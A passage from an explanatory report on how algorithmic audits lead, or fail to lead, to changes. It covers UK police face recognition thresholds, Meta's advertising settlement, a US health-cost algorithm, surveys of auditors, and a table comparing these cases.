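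In 2023 the same laboratory tested the software used by two other UK forces, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, and found no significant demographic differences at a threshold of 0.6, Computer Weekly reported. Those forces could therefore adopt that setting and keep using the software. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police identified possible problems with accuracy and bias and paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by, before the regulator audited it.

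In November 2026 the government announced an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The watchdog's value in a case like this one would depend on whether police had to show it their test results and whether it could order them to change a setting.

### Changes that courts and complaints forced

Public bodies have sometimes abandoned an algorithm. Birhane and colleagues credit the legal non-profit Foxglove with helping to end the use of an algorithm that set English school-leavers' exam grades and another that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to welfare for people with developmental disabilities.

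In these cases the people who investigated the system also represented those it had harmed and could ask a court to act, which few academic auditors can do. Nobody needs to re-test a system that no longer runs, but the process that replaces it may have its own faults, which a lawsuit against the old system doesn't measure.

After an audit it had commissioned, HireVue announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces. Birhane and colleagues point out that it did so only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint may have been decisive, or it may have sped up a change the company already expected to make.

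### What auditors say about follow-up

Famous cases may make audits look more effective than they are, since people are more likely to write about an audit that changed something. Auditors describe much weaker results. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 80% of auditors said they had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. Of the 43 who answered a question about what they lacked, 28 (65%) had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 23 (53%) couldn't require changes before the system went into use.

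The 80% is the share of auditors who had ever seen a recommendation ignored, so it would include an auditor whose clients accepted nine recommendations out of ten. The survey doesn't show what share of recommendations auditees follow. It also had a small, mostly American sample and was done before the first laws requiring AI audits took effect.

One internal auditor said in an interview that companies avoid audits because they don't want to find problems they would then have to fix. Other interviewees said that lawyers prefer a company not to know whether its system discriminates, because that knowledge could be used against it in court. Auditors at companies with this attitude may never get to make recommendations.

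Of all survey respondents, including researchers and campaigners, 89% agreed at least somewhat that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure. Many of those who agreed have never worked inside such a company. But if they are right, most audits can't have much effect, because so few become public. Only four of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their work provided any results, and several said that agreements with clients prevented them from sharing it.

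Birhane and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from published work. They reviewed academic papers along with audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and government agencies, and looked for any documented consequence, even news coverage. Journalists had the most impact, with investigations that led to new laws, lawsuits and the end of a system for allocating donated livers that had favoured rich, urban patients. The effect of academic audits was often unclear. Only 14% of abstracts for academic audits of particular systems mentioned accountability, and few made specific demands. The reviewers conclude that whether an auditor is internal or external matters less than whether the auditor names a target, specifies what should change and reaches people who can press for it.

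This advice is sensible and fits the Gender Shades case, but the comparison between professions is uneven. The researchers collected every academic audit they could find from a set of computing conferences, while for journalism they looked at two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup. An average academic paper would look weak beside the best-known investigations in any field. The search also left out journals such as *Science*, which published the study of the health-cost algorithm.

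### The cases compared

The cases differ in who could force a change, what a fix would cost, who knew about the finding and whether anyone tested the system again:

| Case | Who could compel a change | Was a fix cheap? | Was the finding public? | Did anyone re-test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, IBM and Face++ | No regulator had stepped in | Apparently, since overall accuracy also improved | Yes, with the companies' names | Yes, one of the original auditors |
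| Meta's housing advertisements | The Department of Justice, through the settlement | No, but advertisers bore the cost | Yes | Yes, outside researchers |
| Meta's job and credit advertisements | The settlement didn't cover them | No | Yes | Yes, with one advertisement |
| UK police face searches | The Home Office and police chiefs | Easy to make, but it cut searches with leads by three quarters | Not for over a year | The laboratory tested a replacement, and inspectors checked how police used the software |
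| US health-cost algorithm | State regulators | Probably, since a different prediction target removed most of the bias | Yes | Only on a trial version |
| New York hiring tools | The city can fine an employer for a missing audit, but not for a low ratio | Unknown | Often not | Rarely in a comparable form |

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, especially since researchers chose most of them because they were already well known. Comparisons within a single case are more informative. Meta, for example, applied the same technology more strongly where it had legal targets to meet. UK police chiefs accepted the laboratory's finding and acted on it, then changed their minds within a month when they saw the drawbacks of the fix.

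The downsides of a change matter most to whoever has to make it. Microsoft lost nothing by making fewer errors. Meta could pass the cost of its system on to advertisers. The police only had to change a setting to raise the threshold, but the forces that would lose leads had a say in the decision, and the people at risk of a wrong match did not.

Publishing an audit's findings doesn't guarantee a fix either. The findings on the health-cost algorithm were public, and the developer worked with its critics on a correction. But without a second test in the hospitals, outsiders can't tell whether the corrected version was ever used for patients.

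A second test also requires knowing which version of the system ran in the first. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe poor documentation as one of the main obstacles to auditing, because developers working at speed often treat documentation as optional. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and logs. These records would help an auditor tell a real improvement from a change in the data, if someone has the access and money to repeat the test.
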